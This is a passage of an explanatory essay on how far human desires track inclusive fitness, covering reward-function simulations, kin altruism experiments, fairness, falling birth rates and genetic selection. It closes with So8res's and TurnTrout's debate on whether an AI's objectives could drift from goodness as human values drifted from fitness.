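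Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers there are more dangerous overall than polar bears because hikers meet so many of them, but hikers worry more about bears. A strong inborn fear of large animals with fangs rarely leads to a mistake, because there is seldom a good reason to approach one. There are often good reasons to cross a river, and whether a crossing is safe depends on conditions the hiker can see. This is an anecdote, and supporting the model would require measurements of both the fears and the dangers.

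Rayo and Robson strengthened their claim between versions of the paper. Early in 2013, they called it "incomplete" to say that a desire is proportional to its object's contribution to fitness. In their 2014 revision, they called this view "inaccurate" and wrote that the individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance determines the preference. The example above supports the more careful 2013 version, since the amount of fitness at stake still affects the strength of the desire but does not determine it.

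### Simulated rewards

Computer simulations show how far the most useful desires can be from a desire for fitness. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that lead to more reward. They kept reward separate from fitness, which was the score they gave to the program's whole life. They tried thousands of reward functions to see which produced the fittest learners.

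In one simulation, a program moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step when it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty program could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a reward of −0.01 for being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but programs penalised too heavily for thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

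The gap was far wider in a second environment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the program ate it, a new one appeared at the end of a different corridor. The program could see the worm only when they were on the same square, and it planned without considering which corridors it had just checked. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

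| What the program received reward for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it had not tried recently | 408.7 |

The program that received reward only for eating got stuck because it predicted worms where it had found them before. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the program had not tried recently. The second reward works like curiosity and kept the program searching.

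The best reward function had to do at least as well as fitness itself, since the researchers included fitness-based rewards in their search. The informative results are the size of the gap and the kind of reward that produced it. The programs did not reproduce, so the search for a good reward function was not natural selection. In a later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), programs inherit reward functions from their parents, and whether a program reproduces or dies depends on its age and energy.

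Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to the programs' limitations, such as short lifetimes and poor models of their surroundings. They add that a simple reward for fitness would lead to the best behaviour if a program had enough time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method.

### Executing adaptations

If selection gives people desires that suited past conditions, those desires should persist when conditions change. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides made this a principle of evolutionary psychology. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they argued that present conditions cannot explain how an organism is built, and that its behaviour suits the present, except by chance, only to the extent that the present resembles the past. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as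 adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

Human taste still favours the calories that were scarce when it evolved. It does not adjust itself to maximise fitness. If it did, as LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

The distinction does not confuse two levels of description, even though a chess program also plays to win only by executing instructions. The program works out new moves when the position changes, whereas a taste for sugar does not adjust when sugar stops helping its owner to have children. People do work out new ways to satisfy their tastes. Someone craving chocolate can find a shop in a strange city, using local knowledge in the way Rayo and Robson describe, but they are searching to satisfy the craving, whether or not chocolate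 still improves fitness.

### Would a single desire have been the better design?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more historical explanation in his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Long before animals could reason about distant consequences, their brains learned from rewards that tended to go with reproduction. A squirrel that eats fatty food in autumn may live to mate in spring, but it cannot foresee this, so the food has to taste good now. When human ancestors began to reason about the future, they used this ability to pursue what they already found rewarding. Adding reasoning was a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around a concept of fitness, which nobody had until the twentieth century. Selection for fitness alone thus produced many desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

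He argues that an engineer with foresight would instead have built a creature that wanted only inclusive fitness and was born with the knowledge it needed, such as that fatty food usually helps. It would eat because it knew that starvation prevents reproduction, and explore because it knew that exploration had benefited its ancestors. It would stop eating sweets once they became harmful and would use contraception only if that raised its fitness.

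The economic models partly support him. Samuelson and Swinkels state that an individual with a full understanding of the world does strictly better if it wants only descendants. In their example, it succeeds 55.6% of the time instead of 52.5%. In Rayo and Robson's model, such an individual does no better under ancestral conditions, because the right mix of desires already leads to the best choices. It does better when conditions change and it can abandon food or sex as a means to descendants.

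But the creature would need much more than a list of facts. If it were born believing that 100 grams of fat is best, it could not work out from that alone whether to eat 64, 80 or 96 grams. It would also have to know how reliable the ancestral evidence was compared with its own, for this and every other inborn belief. It would have to use this knowledge from infancy, and quickly enough to act on it. It could save time with rules of thumb, as a chess program does, but it would have to recognise when each rule had stopped working. The program that got stuck in the corridors ate only about one worm, even though its reward matched fitness exactly.

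Wanting only fitness can lower a person's fitness when others can tell what he wants, even if he knows how to maximise it. Robson mentions the economist Robert Frank's suggestion that emotions commit people to a course of action in advance. Suppose two people who hunt together gain 3 units of fitness each, a person who hunts alone gains 1, and one who deserts a partner halfway gains 4. They will never meet again, and each can tell what the other wants. A person who wants only fitness would desert, so nobody will hunt with him and he gains 1. A person who values loyalty for its own sake finds a partner and gains 3.

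A perfectly informed fitness-seeker would see this and make itself loyal if it could, but it would then no longer want fitness alone. Samuelson and Swinkels's result does not cover such cases, because in their model the value of a desire does not depend on what other individuals want or do. Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for a creature that has the right knowledge, can use it with little effort and does not depend on others' trust in its motives, but human ancestors met none of these conditions.

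The explanations also differ about what further selection would do. Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection might turn an intelligent species into true fitness maximisers, and the economist Robin Hanson predicts that our descendants will come to want descendants. In Rayo and Robson's model, selection does not push in that direction while ancestral conditions last, because the existing desires already produce the best choices. Contraception ends those conditions by separating sex from children. Even then, selection need not produce a desire for fitness in general. A slightly stronger desire for children is a small change, like a slightly stronger taste for carrots, and it could spread without anyone having a concept of fitness.

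## How far particular human values can be traced to inclusive fitness

If selection built human desires piece by piece, some should be easier to trace to inclusive fitness than others. Love of relatives is the best place to start, because Hamilton's rule predicts who should receive help and roughly how much. Inclusive fitness theory explains less about fairness and very little about music.

### What people will pay for their relatives

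Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007), in *Kinship and altruism*, measured altruism by how much pain people would bear. They asked 24 Oxford students to hold a sitting position against a wall, without a chair, for as long as they could. The position becomes very painful after about 100 seconds. Every 20 seconds earned 40 pence for either the student or a relative whom the researchers had picked from the student's list.

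The students held out longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, then for more distant relatives. But they did no more for aunts or grandparents (*r* = 1/4) than for cousins (*r* = 1/8), and the men did more for cousins. In a second experiment, with 40 London students, the researchers found no reliable difference between what people endured for themselves and what they endured for parents and siblings. Zulu participants in South Africa also did more for closer relatives, so the general tendency is not limited to British students.

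This design can rank relatives, but it can't test Hamilton's rule exactly, because the pain and the reward rise together. Levy and Lo (2022), in *Hamilton's rule in economic decision-making*, therefore asked 256 people in the United States and Israel for the most they would pay so that someone else received a fixed sum, which was $50 in the American sample. For that sum, the rule predicts $50 for an identical twin, $25 for a sibling, $12.50 for a half-sibling and $6.25 for a cousin. The payments were real, and the procedure made honest answers the best strategy. The average answers were close to the predictions except for identical twins, for whom people offered much less.

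Individual answers varied a lot around the averages. Relatedness explained about 31% of this variation, and adding age, sex, years of living together and whether the recipient was a favourite raised this only to 35%. Across all recipients, the share of the gift that people would pay rose by 0.65 for each unit of relatedness, where Hamilton's rule implies 1, though the low offers to twins would pull this figure down. Money is also a rough substitute for offspring, and Levy and Lo could not rule out that some subjects had heard of the rule.

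Inclusive fitness predicts behaviour less closely outside the laboratory. In *Genetic relatedness predicts South African migrant workers' remittances to their families*, Bowles and Posel (2005) estimated how much money each worker would have to send home to maximise inclusive fitness, given family members' ages and relatedness to the worker. Their estimate predicted actual payments better than average relatedness did, but it accounted for less than a third of the money sent.

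Favouring relatives also does not prove that kin selection is at work. *Family ties*, a study of households and social networks, points out that the rule also depends on how much the recipient needs the help and how much the donor loses by giving it. Social pressure matters too, because relatives who hold each other to their duties can be more generous than the simple rule predicts. In a model from *Extraordinary siblings* (2025), Dmitri needs help from his brothers Ivan and Alyosha. If each acts alone, he should help only when Dmitri gains more than twice what the helper loses. If Ivan promises to match whatever Alyosha gives, then when Alyosha helps, he and Ivan each lose *c* and Dmitri gains 2*b*. Alyosha values his brothers' gains and losses half as much as his own, so he should help when *b* exceeds 1.5*c*.

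### How people recognise a sibling

People can't see each other's genes, so they need clues to who their relatives are. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) proposed two clues for siblings. One is seeing your own mother care for the other child as a newborn, which is normally possible only for the older sibling. The other is the number of years the two children live together. They surveyed more than 600 people about how much they helped their siblings, how disgusting they would find sex with them, and how wrong they thought incest between other people was.

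More years of living together went with more help, more disgust and stronger moral disapproval among people who had not seen their sibling as a newborn. People who had seen the sibling as a newborn showed high altruism and aversion however long the two had lived together. In 128 pairs of subjects and younger siblings, having seen the sibling as a newborn correlated with altruism at 0.32, and at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for having seen the sibling as a newborn.

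Only years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted moral opposition to incest, although the comparison with same-sex siblings rests on just 30 people. This counts against the explanation that no system for recognising kin is needed because stable or traditional families might produce children who are both helpful and opposed to incest. Years together also predicted altruism and sexual aversion towards step-siblings and adoptive siblings whom the subjects knew to be unrelated. These feelings therefore seem to depend on cues of kinship, such as years spent together, even when people know they are not genetically related.

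Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the altruism test in six samples, including a village of about 600 people in Dominica. In five samples, years of living together correlated with altruism at 0.35 to 0.63 when the newborn clue was absent, but showed no reliable link when it was present. The sixth sample, from Argentina, showed only a weak tendency in the same direction. Seeing one's father with the newborn had no detectable effect. Relatedness still predicted altruism after the researchers controlled for both clues, so people must also use other information. *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood* found the same pattern for contact, closeness and help in a large Finnish population survey.

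All this evidence is correlational, since researchers cannot assign babies to families at random. It also does not show that selection produces incest aversion wherever relatives meet. Wilcox's *Incest Isn't Taboo in Nature* reports on a meta-analysis of experiments, which found that most animals do not avoid mating with kin. Lieberman and colleagues made a narrower claim about long-lived species that have few offspring, in which each unhealthy offspring is a serious loss.

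### Children, cousins and partners

Parental love fits inclusive fitness theory well, but it is a weak test of the theory because almost any account of human nature would predict it. Cases where the theory predicts that family feeling will vary in strength are more informative. For example, men, unlike women, can be mistaken about which children are theirs. Sznycer and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 9% of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child, and evidence that men invest less in a child when they suspect it is not theirs.

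Jeon and Buss (2007), in *Altruism towards cousins*, worked out what doubts about fatherhood would imply for cousins before collecting data. If 10% of presumed fathers are not the real father, relatedness to a mother's sister's child stays at 0.125, because the link runs through two mothers (leaving aside doubts about the shared grandfather, which affect all cousins equally). For a mother's brother's child or a father's sister's child, one link runs through a father, which gives 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.113. For a father's brother's child, two links do, which gives 0.101. When 195 Texas students reported how willing they were to help each type of cousin, their answers followed this order. However, cousins whose mothers are sisters may also see more of each other, which culture could explain.

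Love for a husband or wife needs a different explanation, since partners are usually unrelated. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* develops the idea that people can share a genetic interest in the next generation without sharing genes. If a man has children only with your sister, each extra child he has is your niece or nephew, who counts half as much as a child of your own.

### Food and status

A liking for sugar is also easy to explain after the fact, but the explanation can be tested by comparing species. If sweetness is pleasant because sugar fed our ancestors, animals descended from strict meat-eaters should have no use for a sweet taste. Xia Li and colleagues found in 2005 that cats carry a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor. In 2012 Peihua Jiang and colleagues found the gene broken in seven of the twelve species they examined from the order Carnivora, and all seven live on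 meat or fish.

The best evidence about status concerns its effect on reproduction. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. Even a correlation that small could matter over many generations, but it does not show that selection produced a separate desire for status. People might seek status because it brings food, allies and partners, which they want anyway.

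### Reciprocity and fairness

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that helping an unrelated person can benefit the helper if the favour is returned. The chance of a return times its value has to exceed what the helper gives up. *Altruism among siblings* (2009) describes how people do more everyday favours for friends than for relatives, but prefer to help relatives when the sacrifice is as great as donating a kidney. Reciprocity and kin selection together could explain this pattern, since a friend can easily return a favour like a lift to the airport but can hardly return one as large as a kidney.

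Reciprocity does not explain all sharing between households. *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2002) tested whether islanders in the Torres Strait share food as insurance, giving when they have plenty so that they receive when they run short. Generous households did not predictably receive more, and people did not exclude those who took without giving.

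Fairness is harder to explain with a simple kin-selection account. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, in which case neither gets anything. Many people turn down an offer of $2 out of $10. They give up $2 to make the other player lose $8, which Hamilton's rule would favour only if their relatedness were below −1/4. Yet people who dislike inequality will also give money to the same player when they are ahead, which requires a positive *r*. As *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out, relatedness to one person is a single number, so it cannot explain both generosity and spite towards the same player.

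That paper explains fairness as a form of commitment. Someone known to reject insulting offers will receive better ones, just as someone known to value loyalty finds hunting partners. On this account, fairness raises a person's own reproduction even without kinship or repeated dealings, but only if others can tell in advance what the person will do.

Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse made a broader attempt to derive morality from cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), they listed seven kinds of behaviour that, according to evolutionary game theory, solve problems of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting others' property. They then searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of these behaviours. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable.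 The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where a record describes stealing openly as admirable because it shows dominance. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry searched by computer for words linked to the same seven values in records from 196 more societies, and again found most of the values in most societies.

These surveys are good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation. They cannot show that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers looked only for cooperative behaviour and would have missed, for example, a rule about ritual purity. They also do not show that the approval is innate, because every lasting society has to settle disputes over property, and people in different societies could learn the same solutions independently.

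### Is generosity to strangers a mistake?

Cooperation between strangers who will never meet again is the hardest kind to explain by kinship or reciprocity. Economists and anthropologists including Ernst Fehr, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles argue that many people are "strong reciprocators", who give up resources to reward cooperation and punish cheating even when they cannot expect to gain.

Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, describes the classic experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four players each decided how much money to put into a common pot. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every player, so the group received 1.6 units but the contributor lost 0.6. When players could also pay to reduce others' earnings, about 84% did so at least once. The groups changed every round, so punishers could not benefit later from the better behaviour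 they produced. Average contributions rose over time when punishment was available, whereas they usually fall without it.

Critics led by the biologist Stuart West accuse advocates of strong reciprocity of confusing what motivates people to punish with why selection favoured that motive. Vromen thinks this misreads the advocates. They regard strong reciprocity as a motive that itself needs an evolutionary explanation, and they look for one in the joint evolution of genes and culture. For instance, where communities shun people who break norms, genes that make norms easier to absorb can spread.

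The rival view is that people show such generosity in the laboratory because human ancestors mostly dealt with people they would meet again. Kindness therefore usually increased fitness, and people still feel kind when it doesn't. Andrew Delton and colleagues showed in simulations in 2011 that uncertainty about meeting again could be enough to produce this generosity. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit, and the favours returned raise it by 10 if the two people meet again. Helping raises expected fitness whenever the chance of a second meeting is above 10%, so someone who is 85% sure of never seeing the stranger again should still help. On this account, the disposition to be generous is an adaptation, even though some of the acts it produces reduce fitness.

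Advocates of strong reciprocity reply that people do distinguish one-off from repeated encounters and adjust their behaviour. This weakens the claim that people cannot tell the difference, though they may still doubt whether an encounter is really the last. Both sides also have to account for two other findings. Price, in *Punitive sentiment among the Shuar and in industrialized societies*, found similar hostility to free riders among the Shuar, an Amazonian people, and in industrial societies. O'Gorman, Wilson and Miller, in *Altruistic punishing and helping differ in sensitivity to relatedness, friendship, and future interactions*, found that punishing and helping depend in different ways on who the other person is, so a single explanation may not cover both.

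Researchers could test the two accounts by tracking people's generosity over many truly anonymous dealings. If people are generous because of an old expectation of repayment that doesn't apply here, their generosity should shrink as they learn that it isn't repaid, and grow again at any hint that someone is watching. If they have absorbed a norm, their generosity should depend more on what their community approves of, and persist when they are certain that nobody will know.

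### The charge of inventing stories

In 1979 Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould complained that biologists assume every trait has a use, and that when one explanation fails they invent another. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where arches support a dome. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics, but the builders did not create them for that purpose. A trait can likewise be a by-product of other traits, with no use that explains why it exists.

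A researcher's account in PsyPost's *Dance together, bond together* shows why the complaint is a serious one. His team expected shared activity to make people more generous, got a negative result and put the study aside as badly designed. About ten years later, after a study of laughter gave the same result, they concluded that the experiment had been sound and their theory of social life was wrong. Laughing together bonded a group without making its members kinder to strangers. The new theory may be right, but testing it would take a new prediction and fresh data, because a result that suggested the theory cannot also test it.

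The cousin study meets this standard better, because Jeon and Buss derived an order that the data could have contradicted. The sibling work does too, because Lieberman and colleagues predicted that years together would stop mattering once the newborn clue was present. But the philosopher Subrena Smith argued in 2020 that evolutionary psychologists also have to show that the mechanism operating now is the one selection favoured in our ancestors, which present behaviour alone cannot establish.

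A rival explanation is that generosity evolved as a sexual display, in which case generous people should have more success attracting partners. Steven Arnocky and colleagues reported in 2017 that they did, but Lili Judd and colleagues found no such link when they repeated the study, according to PsyPost's *Contrary to prior findings, new study suggests altruism does not predict mating success*. Both studies used modern populations, so the failed replication weakens the 2017 finding but does not rule out every version of the idea.

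### Music, impartial concern and ideals

Music is nearly universal, yet nobody has shown that it raised anyone's fitness. The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake", a by-product that gives us pleasure by stimulating abilities we evolved for language and for making sense of sounds. Darwin thought it began as courtship, and others think it bonded groups. Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested the courtship theory on more than 10,000 Swedish twins in 2015 and found little support for it. The by-product theory would gain support if every ability used in music also served some other purpose, and would lose support if some brain mechanisms served only music and developed without training.

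Impartial concern for strangers is even harder to trace to inclusive fitness. A few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to someone they have never met, which neither kinship nor repayment explains. If such giving is a form of display, it should become rare when donors must stay anonymous. The philosopher Peter Singer suggests that impartial concern is a by-product of the ability to reason, because people who can reason about why their own family's suffering matters can also see that other people's suffering matters for the same reasons. If so, argument alone should sometimes change what people give.

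Some people die for a faith, a nation or a principle. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* notes that, on the usual interpretation of relatedness, *r* cannot exceed 1, so selection cannot favour an act that lowers the actor's fitness more than it raises the recipient's. Armies and religions may evoke feelings that evolved for kin, since they call their members brothers and often house them together. That could explain why people die for comrades, but it hardly explains why someone would die alone for free speech. Such ideals more likely come from teaching, since some have spread within a few generations, too fast for genetic change to explain.

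## Where human behaviour departs from inclusive fitness

Few people die for a principle, and it is hard to say how many such people selection should have produced. Values and fitness are easier to compare using fertility, the number of children people have, because registers record it and selection acts on it. If human values still raised inclusive fitness as well as they once did, people who could afford to raise more children would usually have them.

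Counting children leaves out the help people give relatives, but this help can rarely make up for having a small family. By Hamilton's rule, a woman who has one child fewer to help her sister avoids lowering her inclusive fitness only if her sister has at least two more children than she otherwise would. In rich countries, the sister is probably limiting her family too.

### The demographic transition

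As countries grow richer, their death rates fall and then their birth rates fall, a change called the demographic transition. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finland, describes a first stage in which the average mother goes from having more than five children to fewer than three. In most of Europe, this stage began in the later nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970. In a second stage, women delay having their first child from age 25 or earlier to about 30, and the average often drops below two children per woman.

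The United Nations put the world average at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024. A population in which few children die needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Geruso and Spears (2023) report that population scientists expect the world's population to begin shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today.

Many couples who could raise six children now stop at one or two, whereas biologists expect animals to reproduce more when resources are plentiful. Fewer births do not always mean lower fitness, since a woman who bears six children and loses half raises as many adults as one who bears three and loses none. But these couples have fewer children than they could raise. In modern societies, the link between men's status and their reproductive success has also weakened or even reversed.

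### Do small families pay off later?

A small family could still lead to the most descendants if it made the children richer. For example, if two richer children had four children each and four poorer ones had only one each, the smaller family would have twice as many grandchildren. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* points out that many early studies of low fertility dealt in theory with whether it could lead to more descendants in the long run, without examining what people actually did.

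In 1995, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested the idea by comparing how many children and grandchildren men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, had. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) describes the relationship as close to a straight line. Men with more children had more grandchildren, so small families did not catch up in the next generation. However, the sample was opportunistic and included no women.

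*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, until 2009. People from families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more, were more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes. These advantages were greatest in families that were already well off, and smaller advantages remained two generations later.

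But they did not lead to more descendants. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents with small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they had no more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated how much each member of the original cohort would contribute to future generations. For every living descendant, they multiplied the number of children that person could still expect by the person's relatedness to the cohort member, then summed the results. A granddaughter who could expect 1.2 more children would add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3. The total rose in a straight line with the number of children the cohort member had, even for the largest families. The average cohort member had 1.7 children, far fewer than those with the most descendants had.

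The study compares different couples, and those who had eight children may have been healthier or better at raising them, so it cannot show that a couple with two would have had proportionally more descendants by having eight. Wealth might also protect descendants in a future famine, a benefit that a study of twentieth-century Sweden could not detect. Still, the study found no sign over four generations that small families maximise fitness, and anyone who thinks they do has to explain why.

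The Swedish records also complicate the idea that having children early is always an advantage. If a family is shrinking, early births make it shrink faster, just as they make a growing family grow faster. Suppose two families each average 0.8 daughters per woman, one with generations of 25 years and the other with generations of 33. After a century, the first has shrunk to 0.8⁴ = 41% of its original size and the second to 0.8³ = 51%.

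### Why people have fewer children

Contraception is the simplest explanation for low fertility, but it is incomplete. A desire for sex and affection for the resulting babies were enough to keep people reproducing as long as sex usually led to babies. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes this as adaptive lag, in which selection never shaped people to choose the best family size and contraceptives then separated sex from reproduction. But European birth rates began to fall decades before the contraceptive pill. Contraception also makes it easier for people to have the number of children they want, but doesn't explain why they want so few.

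Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) link small families to wages and schooling. Modern employers pay for skills that take many years to learn, so parents can keep spending on a child's education and keep seeing results. As women's pay rises, they also give up more income by staying at home. In the past, parents who sought wealth and status usually had more surviving children. Now almost all children survive, and few people are too poor to have any, but parents still want wealth and status. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that people have fewer children, and produce and consume more, than would maximise their fitness.

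On this account, status is a proxy value that once helped reproduction and now competes with it. The Swedish results fit, since small families did gain in school marks and income. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer help produce what the family lives on and have fewer relatives available to look after them. Within developing countries, the best evidence that siblings compete for their parents' resources comes from urban and more developed areas, as one would expect if economic development strengthens the competition.

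People also learn from others how many children to want. In a village of relatives, a woman's mother and aunts have a genetic interest in her having children and may encourage it, while her classmates and colleagues have no such interest. Once most of a person's contacts are unrelated, norms could shift a long way towards smaller families over many rounds of learning, even if relatives speak only slightly more favourably of large families than other people do.

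These explanations are compatible, but they predict different patterns. If competition for status matters most, births should fall furthest in families whose children gain most from schooling. If norms matter most, people with the same income and prospects should have fewer children when fewer of their friends and neighbours are relatives.

### Which genes are spreading now

Low fertility does not stop selection, because some people still have more children than others for partly genetic reasons. Selection might eventually bring what people want closer to what raises their fitness.

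Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, measured one such change in Iceland. They gave each person a score that adds up the small effects of about 620,000 genetic markers on education. The score accounts for only 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' education. Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, each extra standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men.

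The difference came mainly from early births. Women with higher scores had their first child later, and the score no longer predicts how many children a woman had if births at age 21 or younger are excluded. Time in education explains only part of the difference. In the smaller group of women whose schooling was known, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 0.097 fewer children, or 0.071 fewer after adjusting for education.

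A mother passes on half her genes, so women's contribution to the change in the population's average score is half the effect for women, divided by their average of 2.84 children. That is a fall of 0.042/2.84 = 0.015 standard deviations per generation, or about 0.005 per decade. Adding the men's contribution and allowing for the later births of people with high scores gives a fall of about 0.010 per decade. This roughly matches the decline that Kong and colleagues observed in the average scores of people born from 1940 onwards.

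At that rate, the average would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score captures only some of the relevant genes. If the genes they could not measure affect fertility in the same way, Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast, and they estimate a loss of 0.3 IQ points per decade. For comparison, an analysis they cite found that measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, a rise that many researchers attribute to environmental changes.

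Selection on similar traits differs between countries and between the sexes. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers who had taken tests for military service. Men in the lowest ability group had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest group had 0.14 more. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on education runs in opposite directions in men and women. Kong and colleagues expect the effect in Iceland to change with social conditions too, and reason that the same variants must once have been advantageous.

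None of these studies shows selection producing a desire for descendants. In Iceland, selection is mainly favouring whatever leads people to have children young, which could include impatience or less interest in long-term plans.

### Could selection reverse the fall in births?

Selection might also act on family size more directly. Collins and Page report that the heritability of fertility, the share of its variation associated with genetic differences, was close to zero before the demographic transition and is now usually between 0.2 and 0.4. Genetic differences that did not matter before can matter in a new environment. For example, a slightly stronger fondness for babies has little effect on family size when sex produces them anyway, but may have a large effect when people can choose whether to have them.

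Collins and Page's fertility forecast follows from the selection term in Fisher's theorem, which is the variance in the number of children divided by the average. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, so this term is 1. If children fully inherited their parents' fertility, the average would rise by one child per generation. With a heritability of 0.3, it rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation, or one child per century.

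They apply this only to countries that have completed the transition and compare the results with a forecast made by the United Nations' method, in which fertility settles around a long-term average.

| | Births per woman, 2095–2100, UN method | With heritable fertility | Population in 2100, UN method | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
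| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 | 660 million | about 800 million |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 | about 500 million | 650 million |

In this model, only chance can make fertility fall once a country has completed the transition, although fertility in rich countries has mostly fallen over the past half-century. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay the recovery, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how much people interact. *How Long Will Population Fall?* contrasts their forecast with others that leave out heritability and have fertility continuing to fall far below replacement.

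Other demographers reply that children can resemble their parents in fertility without the population growing. Suppose women in a high-fertility group average 1.3 daughters each, and other women average 0.6. If nine in ten of the group's daughters stay in it, those who stay outnumber their mothers by 17% (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17), and the group eventually makes up most of the population. If only seven in ten stay, they number 9% fewer than their mothers (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91). Even if one in ten daughters of other women then joins the group, the whole population eventually shrinks by about 3.5% per generation, although daughters still tend to resemble their mothers in fertility.

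This argument works better for customs than for genes. People can keep leaving a religious community at the same rate however large it grows. Children often fail to inherit a gene because one parent lacks it, but that happens less often as the gene becomes more common. A gene for wanting more children could therefore keep spreading, as long as it kept having that effect.

The critics' other point applies to both. Selection can make high-fertility groups a larger share of the population, but it cannot stop their fertility from falling for other reasons. In 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries surveyed, later generations of women had fewer children by age 30. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. If even the most fertile groups come to want fewer than two children,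 the population will shrink regardless of who inherits which traits. The forecast rise of 0.3 children per generation is also small compared with the fall of two or more that has already occurred in many countries.

### Have people kept the objective?

Low fertility supports the weaker of two claims in So8res's essay on fitness, that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value, as the Swedish cohort did. His stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future it made would not be particularly good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses the gap between human behaviour and fitness in his forecasts about uploads.

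He considers it a reasonable reply to the weaker claim that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, because evolution would already have made any such change. The claim is plausible for ancestral conditions, and Rayo and Robson's model gives a reason why. It is much less plausible for modern Sweden, where people with three children had more descendants than people with two, and a slightly stronger wish for another child could have led someone with two to have a third. TurnTrout doubts the reply even for the past, because he thinks evolution cannot directly adjust complex traits such as readiness to cheat when the opportunity arises.

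Some critics point instead to population growth. There are about eight billion people, compared with a few million before farming, and if humans settle other planets, they will have spread their genes further than any other animal. These critics consider the objective of inclusive fitness met if the population has grown, and by that measure human intelligence has been an enormous success.

The size of the human population does not show that people are trying to maximise their fitness. A gene does not become more common relative to its rivals when everyone multiplies equally. The population grew because more children survived while parents were still having many, and its growth slowed as people gained control over births. How people respond to easy opportunities to have more children is better evidence. Many men could father extra children by spending a few afternoons donating to a sperm bank,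 but hardly any of them want to.

Other critics point out that people still love their children, despite contraception and careers. They think people still have fitness as an objective if the attachments that selection produced still work. So8res agrees that people care about their children, but thinks this is consistent with his claim. He counts fitness as a person's objective only if the person puts it ahead of their other values when they conflict, and loving their children does not usually lead people to have as many as they can.

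The two sides also disagree about what happens when people or machines become better at getting what they want. So8res expects small mismatches between objectives to grow, because the best outcomes for two different objectives are often very different. TurnTrout objects that this reasoning would imply that even trivial differences in values lead to very different futures. He imagines a copy of himself that differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and doubts that the two would want very different futures if either became powerful.

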